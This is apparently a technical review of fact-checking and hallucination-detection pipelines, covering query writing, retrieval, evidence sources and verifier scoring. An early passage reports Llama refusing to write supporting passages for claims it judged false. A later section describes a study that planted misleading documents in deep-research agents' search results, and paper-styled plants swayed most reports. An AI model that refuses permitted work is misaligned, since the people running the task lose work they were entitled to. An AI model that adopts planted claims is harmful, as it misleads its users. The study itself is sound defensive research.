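A query that repeats a claim may favour pages that agree with it. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how much a slanted search changes the evidence found. They studied HerO, a fact-checking system that uses a language model to write a short passage about a claim, then searches for similar documents. For each of 500 claims, they had Llama 3.1 write one passage supporting the claim, one refuting it and one giving both sides.

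One claim was that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting passage cited a biography of Jobs, while the refuting passage called the story a popular myth. Across all the claims, only about 42% of the retrieved documents appeared in the results for both the supporting and refuting passages.

The final verdicts nevertheless changed little. This result may not apply to a pipeline that sends a short query to Google and reads ten snippets, because HerO uses a whole paragraph to search a stored collection of documents assembled for fact-checking. Bakke and Heggelund also found that Llama sometimes refused to write a supporting passage for a claim it judged false, which unintentionally biased the search towards evidence against the claim.

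*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much larger effect in models answering questions. The researchers built document collections with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer, then suggested the wrong answer to the model before it began searching. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points, although the effect varied widely between models. The documents supporting each answer used different vocabulary, so a query that repeated the wrong answer's words would tend to find documents supporting it, but the experiment can't separate this effect from a model's tendency to trust a user's suggestion.

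One remedy is to require a search for evidence against the claim. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) includes this rule in its written guidance for a fact-checking agent, which also covers how to write queries for different types of claim and which query patterns to avoid. Finding opposing evidence may not be enough, because in the experiment with planted answers, instructions that led models to open more counter-evidence did not necessarily make their answers more accurate.

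### JointCQ: writing claims and queries together

Xu and colleagues argue that existing pipelines lose context when they extract claims, and that the queries they write aren't specific enough. Their method, JointCQ, trains one model to do both jobs in a single pass. The model reads the question and answer, lists the claims and writes one query for each.

For the training examples, four small open models answered 2,000 English and 2,000 Chinese questions. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then extracted claims from the answers, wrote a query for each claim, and checked its own work one criterion at a time.

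A search query must relate directly to its claim (relevance), focus on the core information (conciseness) and use natural language that works in Google Search (usability). The criteria for the claims themselves are entailment, coverage and decontextualization, adapted from Metropolitansky and Larson's work.

Only 61.8% of claims met the decontextualization criterion at the first attempt, compared with more than 90% for each of the other criteria. One claim failed because it said "the archive" includes scripts without identifying the archive as Robert De Niro's. More than 98% of queries met the criteria for conciseness and usability. Either Qwen3-32B already wrote good queries or it judged them leniently.

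Xu and colleagues generated new claims and queries for the examples that failed until they had more than 3,000 good examples. They selected 1,000 in each language, then used 1,800 of these 2,000 to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the other 200 for validation.

### What JointCQ's results show about queries

The main test used 1,000 answers, half in English and half in Chinese, from ANAH, a collection with human labels for hallucinations. To test whether separate queries helped, Xu and colleagues also ran JointCQ with the claims themselves as queries and everything else unchanged. The F1 score for detecting hallucinated sentences fell by 4.82 points across the two languages.

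That figure counts sentences without a clear verdict as free of hallucinations. The drop is 4.00 points in the next table, which excludes those sentences.

| Version | F1 for hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|
| Full JointCQ | 74.2 |
| Trained with filtered queries but unfiltered claims | 72.9 |
| Trained without any filtering | 72.3 |
| Trained with filtered claims but unfiltered queries | 71.2 |
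| Larger model, not fine-tuned, writing claims and queries separately | 71.0 |
| Claims used as queries | 70.2 |
| FacTool | 69.4 |

Using the claims themselves as search queries rarely left the verifier without usable evidence. It reached a verdict on 1,625 sentences, almost as many as the 1,641 with separate queries, but more of the verdicts were wrong. The verifier's instructions may contribute to these errors because they define a hallucination as a claim that relevant search results do not support. If a query finds pages on the right topic that omit the disputed detail, the verifier can reject a true claim.

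The evidence for writing claims and queries together is weaker. The version with separate steps also replaced the trained 14-billion-parameter model with an untrained 32-billion-parameter one, so the improvement may come from the training instead. Filtering only the claims gave a lower score than no filtering, which suggests differences of a point or so mean little. Xu and colleagues didn't test keywords against questions, so the experiment supports separate queries in general but not any particular form.

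Results for whole answers were closer. JointCQ correctly classified 74.20% of the ANAH answers as containing a hallucination or not, against 71.40% for FacTool, a difference of 28 answers. On the English half, FacTool had a slightly higher F1 (77.33 against 76.95). The second test used 206 Chinese answers from HalluQA. JointCQ had the highest accuracy, at 80.58%, but HaluAgent, which uses a small model to select from several tools, had a higher F1 (83.75 against 83.05).

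JointCQ makes one search per judgement, compared with two for FacTool, and an average of 4.93 model calls per answer, compared with 13.40. HaluAgent is close to JointCQ, at 1.38 searches and 5.24 calls. Checking 200 answers with JointCQ took 599 seconds on four powerful graphics processors, or about three seconds per answer, and searching took half of that time. All of JointCQ's models are open, whereas FacTool ran on GPT-4.1.

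The main limitation for checking long texts is that the ANAH answers were short, averaging fewer than two sentences. A model that has to write 35 claims and then 35 queries in one pass could make mistakes that this test wouldn't reveal. Xu and colleagues note that JointCQ would need more work and testing for tasks other than answering general questions. JointCQ also depends on the quality of Google's results.

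### One query or several?

Several queries can compensate for a bad one, which is why FacTool pairs a question with keywords. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) tested how many queries are useful. Its system, running on GPT-4o-mini, splits a claim into parts and writes varied queries for each part, using synonyms and alternative phrasings.

Trinh and colleagues recommend using three or four queries per claim. With claims that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, the system's F1 rose from 0.472 with one query to 0.600 with three, then fell to 0.538 with five. With scientific claims, it rose from 0.462 with one query to 0.770 with three. They think queries beyond the third were often redundant or brought in irrelevant material, although the most complex claims benefited from four or five.

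Each figure comes from at most 100 claims, so the exact peak is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show that different wordings caused the improvement, because the system reads one full web page for every query. Reading three pages from a single search might have helped as much as three queries did.

Designers at least agree that the queries for a claim should differ from each other. *OpenFC* (2026) instructs its fact-checking model to send a few diverse queries. *PASS-FC* (2025) writes two queries per claim, a narrow one to find precise matches and a broad one to avoid missing evidence. It makes heavy use of search operators, such as quotation marks for exact phrases and "site:" to search one website. For the Curie claim, the narrow query might put her name in quotation marks and search only the Nobel Prize website, while the broad one might ask what prizes she won.

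*FactBench* (2024) also aims to balance specific results against breadth, but with a single query that it refines over several rounds. Its instructions favour the natural language of an ordinary user and allow search operators only when they would help significantly. An operator can exclude the right page. For example, a search for the exact phrase "Marie Curie" could miss a page that calls her "Marie Skłodowska Curie".

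More queries also cost more. Sending one query first and adding others only when the verifier can't reach a verdict would be cheaper, but it wouldn't catch cases in which the first query led to a confident but wrong verdict.

### How often is the query to blame?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 separate bad queries from other search failures. Their percentages don't apply directly to pipelines that check claims, because the studies looked at models answering questions. A claim already contains a proposed answer, which gives the query writer more to work with than a question does but also makes it easier to write a query that assumes the answer is correct.

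Kale tested four models with built-in web search, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on 783 questions about fixed facts and 288 about facts that had recently changed. Annotators sorted wrong answers into three groups:

- **Query failures**, such as the search for "OKF CEO".
- **Source failures**, where the query was sound but the results weren't good enough. One model searched for Mozambique's president in 1996 and relied on a newspaper article from 1975.
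- **Evidence failures**, where the model misused good results. One found a list of Olympic host cities that included Paris in 2024, but named Tokyo as the latest.

Query failures accounted for 50% to 60% of errors on fixed facts, depending on the model, and 39% to 47% of errors on recent facts. Source failures were about as common as query failures for recent facts. Evidence failures were the least common in both sets.

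These figures are rough and probably overstate the role of queries. When an answer had several faults, the annotators recorded only the earliest one that could explain the error, and the query is the first step. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. GPT-5's three shares for recent facts total 106.8%. Kale reports sampling 150 wrong answers per model on fixed facts, but GPT-5's accuracy of 90.7% leaves only about 73 wrong answers.

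Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, reached a different conclusion with stronger models and harder questions. They first check whether the search results contained the necessary evidence. If not, a language model judges whether the queries specified the right subject, time and fact. They attribute the failure to the search engine if the queries did, and to the queries otherwise. In a separate test, they give the answering model the right pages, alone and then mixed with others, to see whether it can use them. One wrong answer can therefore count as both a search failure and a reasoning failure.

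For GPT-5.4, 27.8% of the reviewed failures involved the queries or the search engine, and 88.9% involved reasoning about the results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.1% and 100%. The models often had the right evidence but followed conflicting or outdated pages. The sample is small, since the test had only 144 questions and GPT-5.4 answered 70% correctly.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kale allowed at most two searches per question and chose facts that a single search should find, so one poor query could easily decide the outcome. Hu and colleagues chose complex questions about fast-changing facts, for which a search often returns contradictory answers. A pipeline that sends one query for a simple claim is closer to Kale's setup, although a claim about a recent event could suffer from both a poor query and contradictory results.

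*Doctor-RAG* (2026), a system for fixing failed answers, separates misdirected searches from sound ones that miss the evidence. A better query could fix a misdirected search, such as one with the wrong names, unsupported assumptions or vague wording. If a sound search misses the evidence, the system may need another search engine or knowledge source.

If a pipeline searches again, slightly rewording the query is unlikely to be enough. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of agents searching document collections, found that effective agents tried a substantially different query after a failure. For example, if "second Nobel Prize in Physics" returned only pages about John Bardeen, replacing "Prize" with "award" would probably return the same pages, while adding Curie's name and removing "Physics" could lead to pages about her 1911 prize.

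## When is the retrieved evidence good enough?

The quality of the evidence depends on what the knowledge source contains and which parts of it reach the verifier. A true claim may have no page about it, however well the query is worded, or the search results may include the right page but cut off the sentence that would settle the claim.

### Choosing a knowledge source

Volunteers edit Wikipedia closely, but it has no article on many subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), in which language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, found that Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects the models came up with. It checks claims about the rest against 133 web domains chosen for quality.

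The open web covers more, but a pipeline retrieves only a small part of it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gathered web documents on 100 subjects and used a language model to compare their contents. On average, 20 documents contained 55% of the information found in 50 documents and 41% of that found in 200. A pipeline that retrieves ten results will probably miss many minor details.

Knowledge graphs can return a single clean value, such as a place of birth in FLEEK. But *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) points out that graph methods often assume that each claim is a single fact about entities already in the graph, which is rarely true of a model's free text. For text sources, *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) searches Google, Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical research. It cites earlier work that found Wikipedia stronger on popular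 claims and PubMed more precise on technical ones.

| Knowledge source | What it covers | How current it is | Does a second run see the same evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy of Wikipedia | Mostly well-known subjects | Frozen on the day of the copy | Yes |
| Knowledge graph | Simple facts about listed entities | Varies by entry | Yes, if someone stores a copy |
| Open web, through a search engine | The most, with uneven quality | New pages mixed with old ones | Not reliably |
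| Expert collection, such as medical guidelines | One field in depth | As current as the edition | Yes, with the same edition |

The choice of evidence source can affect factuality scores more than the differences those scores are meant to measure. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained one model with five methods intended to make it more accurate. Switching the evidence source changed the scores more than any of the methods did.

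### Finding and ranking passages

A pipeline needs a way to pick a few passages from the collection it searches. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, compare the main options. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, adjusting for passage length. Dense retrieval uses a model to turn the query and each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's.

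For the claim that Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Physics, keyword search would favour passages containing "second", "Nobel" and "Physics". Dense retrieval might also find a sentence that shares almost no words with the claim, such as one stating that the Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured her again in 1911 for discovering radium and polonium.

Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges the two lists. Pavlíček and colleagues give each passage $d$ the score

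$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{L} \frac{1}{60 + r_L(d)}$$

where $r_L(d)$ is its rank in list $L$, counting from zero, and the sum includes only the lists in which it appears. A passage in 20th place on both lists scores 2/79, or about 0.025. One that tops a single list and is missing from the other scores only 1/60, or about 0.017. The formula therefore favours passages that both methods find. A slower model, the reranker, then reads the claim alongside each candidate and reorders them, and the verifier receives eight passages at most.

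The retrieval method can make a large difference. *Facts&Evidence* (2025), a tool that shows readers the evidence for each claim, picks out relevant sentences from web pages. On ChatGPT's answers, its F1 was 0.46 with BM25 and 0.84 with the best embedding model. The size of the gap is uncertain because another experiment in the paper reached at most 0.68 on the same answers.

Some claims can only be checked by combining several passages. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France." One passage states that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search could easily miss it.

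The size of the collection also matters. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 293 claims twice with the same model. They first searched small stores of passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, then the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with hybrid retrieval fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Results from a small, hand-picked collection are therefore a poor guide to how a pipeline will perform on the web.

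### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

In their 2024 VeriScore study, Song and colleagues measured how often Google results are enough to support or contradict a claim. They searched for the exact wording of 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from models' answers. Annotators read up to ten results per claim, each with a title, link and snippet. They marked a claim as supported only if the results supported every part of it, and as contradicted if a result contradicted any part.

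| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: no evidence on some part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: results disagreed | 7 | 2.2% |

The labels seem fairly reliable, since all three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims that they all read.

Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one label, "unsupported", because so few claims were contradicted and the models they tried as verifiers had done worse with three labels. The search had found evidence against only 16 of the 144 claims in the merged group, including nine contradicted claims and seven on which results disagreed. A text made up of all 320 claims would have a factual precision of 55%, although the search had found evidence against only 5% of them. An editor who deleted every unsupported claim would remove 128 claims that the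 search had found no evidence against.

The inconclusive claims weren't necessarily true, either. Some were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed systematic review in a journal on nicotine. For others, the results covered the parts of the claim but not the connection between them. In a separate check of 80 claims, Song and colleagues found no snippet that mentioned both stuffed tigers and Japan before the Meiji era, so the verifier couldn't confirm that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers. Claims such as "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge" would take many documents to assess. An invented detail about an obscure person would also usually be inconclusive, because nobody is likely to have published a denial.

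Missing support is stronger evidence against a claim when the verifier has the whole source, as with the company policy that never mentioned priority email support. On the web, it may only mean that the search failed. The verifier can also misjudge evidence that the search did find. In Pavlíček and colleagues' small stores, a pipeline using hybrid retrieval and a single judgement labelled 34 claims "not enough information" that annotators had found to be true or false, although the verifier had received the complete evidence for 33 of them.

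Separate labels help only if the final result keeps them. The verifier in *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives different labels to claims that are refuted, claims with conflicting evidence, and claims with too little evidence. All three count against the text in the final score, so a reader needs the individual verdicts to tell them apart.

Song and colleagues also recorded how often each result was useful, meaning it supported or contradicted the claim. The first result was useful 35.6% of the time, and the next four were each useful more than 30% of the time. Results six to nine ranged from 27.0% to 29.2%, and the tenth dropped to 13.3%, perhaps partly because some searches returned fewer than ten results. A pipeline that reads only the top three therefore discards results that are nearly as likely to be useful, though some may repeat the first three.

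### Snippets or full pages?

The snippets that Wan and colleagues collected averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged about 7,054. When their system, FaStfact, can't settle a claim from the model's own knowledge, it searches for the claim, downloads the full pages and splits them into chunks. It then uses BM25 to select the chunks closest to the claim for the verifier.

The FaStfact paper illustrates the benefit of better evidence with the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's ten snippets contained growth rates only for other periods, and its verdict was "not enough evidence". FaStfact found a page with a table of yearly sales, which rose from 296.65 million phones in 2010 to 1,423.90 million in 2015. Its verifier calculated the growth for each year, from 59.1% in the first to 14.4% in the last, and correctly rejected the claim.

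The verifier was right to reject the claim, but its reasoning was flawed. It rejected the claim because growth varied from year to year, but "27% annually" could mean an average. The average implied by the table is about 37%, so the claim is still wrong, but the verifier would have rejected a correct claim of 37% for the same reason. Full pages also give the verifier more errors along with more evidence. Eight of the ten chunks came from one web page, which elsewhere states that manufacturers shipped 43 billion smartphones in 2023, although its own table gives sales of 1.34 billion for that year.

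This is a single example, and Wan and colleagues' wider comparison changes both the evidence and how claims are extracted. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) ran a more direct test in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive, and let seven model set-ups search for them. Searching raised accuracy on true-or-false claims by 27 to 42 points, but models often answered from the search snippets without opening a page. Those answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

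The models chose when to open a page, so that comparison can't show that reading it made the difference. Walters and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with 50 outdated claims, each naming an athlete's former club. The table shows how often three models wrongly accepted them.

| Evidence available | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
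| Ten search results, with the option to open pages | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page, placed in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt nearly eliminated the error for two of the models and halved it for the smallest, qwen3-8b. That model did far worse with search results than with no evidence. One likely reason is that many searches returned both the old club and the current one. The snippets named the old club for 70% of the sports facts and the current club for 72%.

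The test somewhat overstates what a pipeline would gain, because the researchers already knew which page had the answer. In the search condition, gpt-oss-20b and qwen3-8b also couldn't open every page on the list, though this limit didn't affect gemma-4-31b, which never tried to open one. A pipeline that gives its verifier only snippets is always in the weaker position, because the verifier can't read further.

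How much a snippet leaves out depends on the type of fact. Snippets contained the current value for 90% of the financial facts, such as quarterly revenue, but for only 8% of changes to US drug labels, where the answer is deep in a long document. A pipeline could save time by using snippets for headline figures and opening the full page only for details.

Opening a page can fail because the site blocks automated readers or charges for access. *SEEK* (2026) points out that dividing a page into fixed chunks can also cut off the decisive information. Adding more surrounding text may not help. When *Facts&Evidence* doubled the context around each of three passages, its F1 on ChatGPT's answers fell from 0.68 to 0.64. With one passage instead of three, F1 was 0.23. Part of the gap between one and three passages may come from the tool's scoring rule, which flags a sentence if any passage fails to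 support it, so extra passages produce more warnings.

### The cardiology experiment: changing only the retrieval

Most comparisons between pipelines change several stages at once, but *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) changed only the retrieval. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims. GPT-4.1-mini then verified the same claims using four retrieval set-ups, each of which supplied the five closest passages.

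The coarse set-up kept each table of recommendations whole, while the fine one made every recommendation a separate passage. The other two set-ups used the fine passages but searched only the relevant guideline, or only the relevant section of it. The researchers ran everything three times and reviewed all 606 claims that the verifier had rejected. They found 59 distinct hallucinations, many of which the verifier had rejected more than once.

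| Retrieval set-up | Claims rejected | Of these, real hallucinations | Distinct hallucinations caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse passages | 141 | 63 (44.7%) | 42 |
| Fine passages | 154 | 72 (46.8%) | 42 |
| Fine passages, right guideline only | 157 | 71 (45.2%) | 43 |
| Fine passages, right section only | 154 | 78 (50.6%) | 47 |

Using finer passages alone caught no new hallucinations, but it caught some of the same ones more often. Restricting the search to the right section gave the best result on both measures, though it required knowing which section each question came from. That is realistic for a doctor consulting a particular chapter but not for a general chatbot.

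The differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Repeating the check mattered more. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The 59 include only errors that at least one set-up caught, so the true share is lower for all four set-ups.

Retrieving better passages from the guidelines could not have prevented every false alarm. Of the 606 rejected claims, 50 were correct according to another source and didn't directly contradict the guidelines. Another 37 followed a different edition of a guideline. For claims like these, the pipeline needs a broader collection of sources or a note for the reader on which edition it used.

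### Outdated, conflicting and planted sources

Outdated pages are especially dangerous because they were once correct and often come from reputable sites. In one case from Walters and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had to check in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched PayPal's website, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the claim with a link to an old company article, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. A cut-off date, such as the one *OpenFC* gives its fact-checking model, wouldn't prevent this because it only excludes evidence that is too new.

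Designers have to decide what verdict to give when sources disagree. *Facts&Evidence* gives every passage equal weight and reports the percentage that support the claim, so a blog counts as much as a government website unless the user excludes blogs. Fang and Mackenzie report that FactSearch marks a claim as not factual when sources conflict, and they consider this the safer mistake.

They use this caution to explain why FactSearch had lower precision than FacTool on whole answers (76.9% against 87.5%). But FactSearch also had higher recall (76.9% against 60.9%). If both systems count correct answers as the positive class, as FacTool does, then FactSearch was more lenient than FacTool rather than stricter.

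*Contradiction to Consensus* looks for disagreement by searching for both a claim and its negation, but a useful negation can be hard to write. One of the paper's examples turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight". The two sentences mean the same thing, so the second search could return more support for the original claim.

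A source may also be deliberately misleading. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that argued for a false conclusion and added them to the search results of AI agents that research a question and write a report. With one planted document, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with none when no document was planted. Adding up to four more raised the figure to at most 61.0%.

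The documents' appearance mattered more than their position in the results. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like research papers, and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Moving the documents from the top of the results to the bottom changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a defence that resembles a hallucination-detection pipeline, in which a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim. For one of the agent systems, this cut the adoption rate from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the planted document again and treat it as confirmation. Five models had each identified every one of these documents as misleading when asked to check it directly. But a verifier usually has to decide whether a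 document supports a claim, and a planted document does support the claim even though it is misleading.

One protection is to accept only approved sources. For a benchmark of Japanese claims, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) admits only sites vetted by an outside institution, such as those of companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and sources that Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly accepted. It excludes blogs, as well as two fact-checking sites whose articles might give away the verdict. Excluding fact-checking sites makes sense for a test, but a pipeline for real users would have reason to keep them. An approved list also reduces coverage, so more true claims will end up without support.

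### Can someone repeat the check?

Search results change as pages appear, disappear and move in the rankings, so the same claim can get a different verdict a month later. Companies that sell access to search engines can also change their ranking methods without notice. Fang and Mackenzie built FactSearch partly to depend less on these companies. It queries five search engines (Brave, Qwant, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Startpage) through SearXNG, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. Users control which engines it queries and pay nothing for searches. With a paid OpenAI model, checking a five-claim answer costs about $0.018.

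Free search doesn't appear to have hurt accuracy, since FactSearch scored 91% on FacTool's questions, while FacTool, which used Google, scored 84%. But this isn't a clean test of the search engines, because Fang and Mackenzie didn't rerun FacTool, and the two systems probably didn't judge the same claims. FactSearch averaged 3.2 claims per answer, and FacTool averaged 4.7.

FactSearch makes the settings repeatable, but the five engines still update their indexes, and Fang and Mackenzie expect results to vary over time even if nothing else changes. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark that also relies on web searches, saves every response from the search engine, so a later run with the same query, settings and date limit reads the saved copy. If a language model words the query even slightly differently, though, the program searches the live web again.

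A fixed collection of web pages avoids that problem, since every new query runs on the same pages. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers two, one with about 10 billion pages from 2022 and another with English pages gathered between 2013 and 2024. However, both are too old to confirm recent events. Enrique Lores became PayPal's chief executive in 2026, and a pipeline using either collection would label that claim unsupported every time.

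## How are verdicts reached and turned into a score?

A verifier should judge a claim only by the evidence it receives. If the only passage about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize gives the year but not the field, the verifier should label the claim that the prize was in Chemistry as unsupported, even though the claim is true and the verifier's model probably learned it in training. The pipeline then combines the verdicts into a result for a sentence, an answer or a whole model, using a rule that can hide or multiply the verifier's mistakes.

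### Two labels or three

Some verifiers label each claim "supported" or "not supported", while others use three labels, separating contradicted claims from inconclusive ones. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small verifier of the same name, uses two labels because contradictions are rare in its test data. Song and colleagues merged their labels partly for the same reason. Two labels are enough to calculate factual precision, since contradicted and inconclusive claims lower it equally. Three labels are more useful for correcting a text, because they distinguish contradicted claims that need correction from inconclusive ones that need another search.

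A verifier that has only a few labels to choose from will often guess the right one. *Veri-R1* (2025) tries to prevent guessing by rewarding a verifier during training for its evidence as well as its label, which can be "support", "refute" or "not enough info". The evidence part of the reward is highest when the verifier retrieves all the relevant evidence and nothing else.

### A general model or a small trained one?

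The easiest verifier to set up is a general language model with written instructions. FActScore's program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False". If the model's provider doesn't share those probabilities, the program searches the reply for the two words instead.

This gets expensive over thousands of answers, so some researchers train a small model only to verify claims. MiniCheck's best version has 770 million parameters and was trained partly on examples that GPT-4 helped write. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. For the fact that Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Chemistry, one sentence might say that she won her second prize in 1911, and the other that her 1911 prize was in Chemistry. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing both sentences, which supports the claim, and a similar document missing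 one of them, which doesn't.

The researchers made a second set of examples from real documents by removing sentences one at a time and relabelling the claims after each removal. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, which they combined with 21,000 from an existing collection.

The MiniCheck paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines human-labelled claims from ten datasets. MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on it, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. But MiniCheck gives no explanation for its verdicts, so finding the wrong detail in a long claim requires checking each part separately.

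*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested newer general models on eleven datasets from the same benchmark. The published scores average 87.0 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 83.7 for GPT-4o and 61.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that a small model needs special training for this task. The scores are not a reliable measure of progress since 2024. GPT-4o beat GPT-4's earlier result by four or five points on two of the datasets but by almost 20 on ExpertQA, so the labels or the scoring had probably changed too.

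Two verifiers with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with Jev on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev is a commercial model that returns a label and a probability but writes no text.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims approved, of 198 | 46 | 28 |
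| Supported claims rejected, of 297 (calculated) | 54 | 79 |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

GPT-6 Astra is the better choice where a missed hallucination could do harm, but Jev raises fewer false alarms and costs far less. In another test, do Rosario and Atef accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was high and sent the other claims to GPT-6 Astra. This scored 74.1% at about a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost, but sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well, so Jev's probabilities were little help in finding its mistakes.

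The test may understate what GPT-6 Astra can do. The instructions told it to give only a label, and it answered 407 of the 495 claims without any internal reasoning. A higher effort setting raised its score by only 0.3 points, but that run used the same instructions. Do Rosario and Atef also ran MiniCheck, but excluded it because their version scored so low that they suspected a fault in their set-up. The test therefore doesn't show whether MiniCheck still keeps up with leading models.

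In a specialist field, it matters a great deal which small model is used. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts on veterinary answers with those of veterinary students and practitioners. The correlation was 0.78 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among open models with about 30 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.72 for Gemma 4 to 0.40 for Nemotron 3, and the worst models were too lenient.

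### Reading a document twice

RT4CHART, the method of Yu and colleagues, checks each claim in an answer twice, first against extracts of the supplied document and then against all of it. It adapts retromorphic testing, a way to test software that has no single correct output. The tester works backwards from the output to check whether it is consistent with the input. RT4CHART does this by tracing each claim back to sentences in the document.

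In the first pass, the verifier compares the claim with overlapping 25-sentence extracts and gives it a provisional label. The label is "contradicted" if any extract contradicts the claim, "entailed" if none contradicts it and at least one supports it, and "baseless" if none does either.

In the second pass, the verifier reads the whole document. If an extract supported or contradicted the claim, the verifier also receives that extract as a hint about where to look. If the claim seemed baseless, the verifier searches without a hint. In each case it has to find the evidence again, because the surrounding text may change the meaning. For example, a refund policy might cover all customers in one extract but exclude sale items in a later section.

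Any rule for combining extracts makes one kind of mistake more likely. MiniCheck accepts a claim if a single document supports it, so every extra document is another chance to approve a false claim. If the verifier wrongly found support in 3% of documents, a false claim checked against ten documents would pass 26% of the time, assuming independent errors. RT4CHART's first pass can instead flag a true claim, because one mistaken contradiction outweighs any number of supporting extracts.

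The benefit of the second pass depended on the test. The table shows how well RT4CHART identified answers containing a hallucination. Recall is the share of those answers it flagged, and precision is the share of flagged answers that contained one.

| Test set | Passes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | One | 85.1% | 65.5% | 74.0 |
| | Two | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6 |
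| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | One | 81.1% | 88.1% | 84.5 |
| | Two | 78.1% | 92.0% | 84.5 |

In the free-trial example, the second pass cleared a true claim that had looked baseless, but these figures imply that overall it increased the number of flagged answers by 8% to 10%. The choice of model mattered more than the second pass. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised F1 to 88.7 on the smaller set and lowered it to 79.5 on the larger one.

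Yu and colleagues emphasise that the best competing system scored only 42.4 on RAGTruth++. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini, the model inside RT4CHART, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 72.7. RT4CHART had a larger advantage over the single prompt in locating errors within an answer, with an F1 of 40.4 against 8.1.

### How errors cancel in an average

FActScore reports only the share of facts that the source supports, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If a verifier wrongly approves $a$ of $n$ facts and wrongly rejects $r$ of them, then

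$$\text{estimated share} - \text{true share} = \frac{a - r}{n}$$

If a verifier checks 100 facts, wrongly approves ten and wrongly rejects ten others, the errors cancel out and it reports the correct share of supported facts despite 20 wrong verdicts. A verifier whose only errors are eight wrong approvals overstates that share by eight percentage points.

Min and colleagues found this effect when they compared verifiers on InstructGPT's biographies, for which the human score was 42.5. In the table, F1 measures how well each verifier identified individual unsupported facts.

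| Verifier | Estimated FActScore | Distance from human score | F1 for unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 50.0 | 7.5 | 52.2 |
| Inst-LLAMA with retrieved passages | 56.6 | 14.1 | 78.7 |
| Inst-LLAMA with retrieved passages and a word-level check | 41.1 | 1.4 | 83.2 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6 | 5.1 | 87.5 |

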